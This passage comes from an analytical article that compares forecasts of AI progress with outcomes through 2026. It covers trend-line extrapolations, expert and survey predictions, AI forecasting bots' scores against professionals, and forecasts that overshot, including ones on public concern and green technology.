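| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3.4 to 3.5 hours | 3.6 or 6.3 hours | probably 7 to 10 hours by November | line |

The FrontierMath line comes from Cotra's own post. She extended the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from 154 points at its recent rate of 15.5 points a year and got 169, which corresponds to about 85% on FrontierMath. She then lowered her guess to 80% because scores usually rise more slowly near saturation, but the adjustment moved her guess further from the outcome.

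The trend lines have a narrow lead, but the table doesn't show that they are generally better. The RE-Bench line was for simpler software setups than the one that produced the actual result, which partly explains why people did better there. In the last row, the choice between two published growth rates matters more than the choice between people and lines. Many of the people were also extending trend lines of their own, which is probably why the two columns are so often close.

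Steinhardt's success on MATH came when the record contained one huge jump whose causes he could examine. Short, noisy records can also mislead in the other direction. Metaculus regularly scores a team of AI forecasting bots against professional forecasters, where zero is a draw. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) lists the bots' scores for the four quarters to mid-2025 as −11.3, −8.9, −17.7 and −20.0. A straight line through those scores falls by 3.5 points a quarter and would reach about −30 or lower by spring 2026. The actual scores were −1.25 that spring and −0.26 in the summer, the latter statistically level with the professionals.

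In October 2025, Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger quoted two guesses about when AI would match the best human forecasters in *How well can large language models predict the future?* The statistician Nate Silver had said 10 to 15 years, and the economist Tyler Cowen had said one to two. By July 2026, AI had probably done so on the Forecasting Research Institute's own benchmark, according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Cowen's guess was much closer, though slightly too long.

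### Where people expected too much

AI Digest's respondents expected the share of Americans who call technology the country's most important problem to rise about fivefold, to 2%. Some expected job losses and safety worries to make AI a leading public concern within the year. The share rose only to about 0.6%, so a forecast of no change would have been closer. Cotra's forecast for 2025 was also too high, and she forecast 2% again for December 2026, with a range from 1% to 7%.

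The participants in the 2022 tournament who underestimated AI progress also overestimated progress in green technology, so their low AI forecasts did not come from a general doubt about new technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 per kilogram in 2024, depending on the group, but it cost $7.50. Their median forecasts of how much carbon dioxide machines would remove directly from the air were 32 to 60 times too high.

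Some forecasts have also overestimated the pace of AI progress. Steinhardt's contestants expected the best model to score 70.4% on resisting deliberately altered images, but it scored 66.6%. An analysis of 64 Metaculus questions on AI from July 2021, which Open Philanthropy cites, found weak and inconclusive evidence that the crowd expected faster progress than occurred. In Todd's comparison, leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress over the 18 months to October 2026. He reckons that what they predicted for six months ahead tended to take six to 18 months.

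| Forecast | Rate assumed | Rate realised | Outcome and stated interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's contest (2021), MATH | 6 points in a year | 43 points | far too low; outside the 90% interval |
| AI Digest survey, FrontierMath | 38 points in a year | 39 points | almost exact; inside 77% of respondents' 80% intervals |
| AI Digest survey, revenue | 2.5- to 3.4-fold a year | 4.8-fold | too low by half; inside 58% of respondents' 80% intervals |
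| LEAP experts (2026), 80% time horizon | doubling every 7 months | about 3 months, inferred from the 50% horizon | too low by at least half; no interval for the group |
| AI researchers (2024), problem of Millennium Prize rank | solution in about 2054 | solution in September 2026 | about 28 years early; median only |
| Cotra (January 2026), revenue | 3.6-fold a year | at least 3.3-fold by July | probably above her median; 60% interval of $60 billion to $300 billion, year not over |
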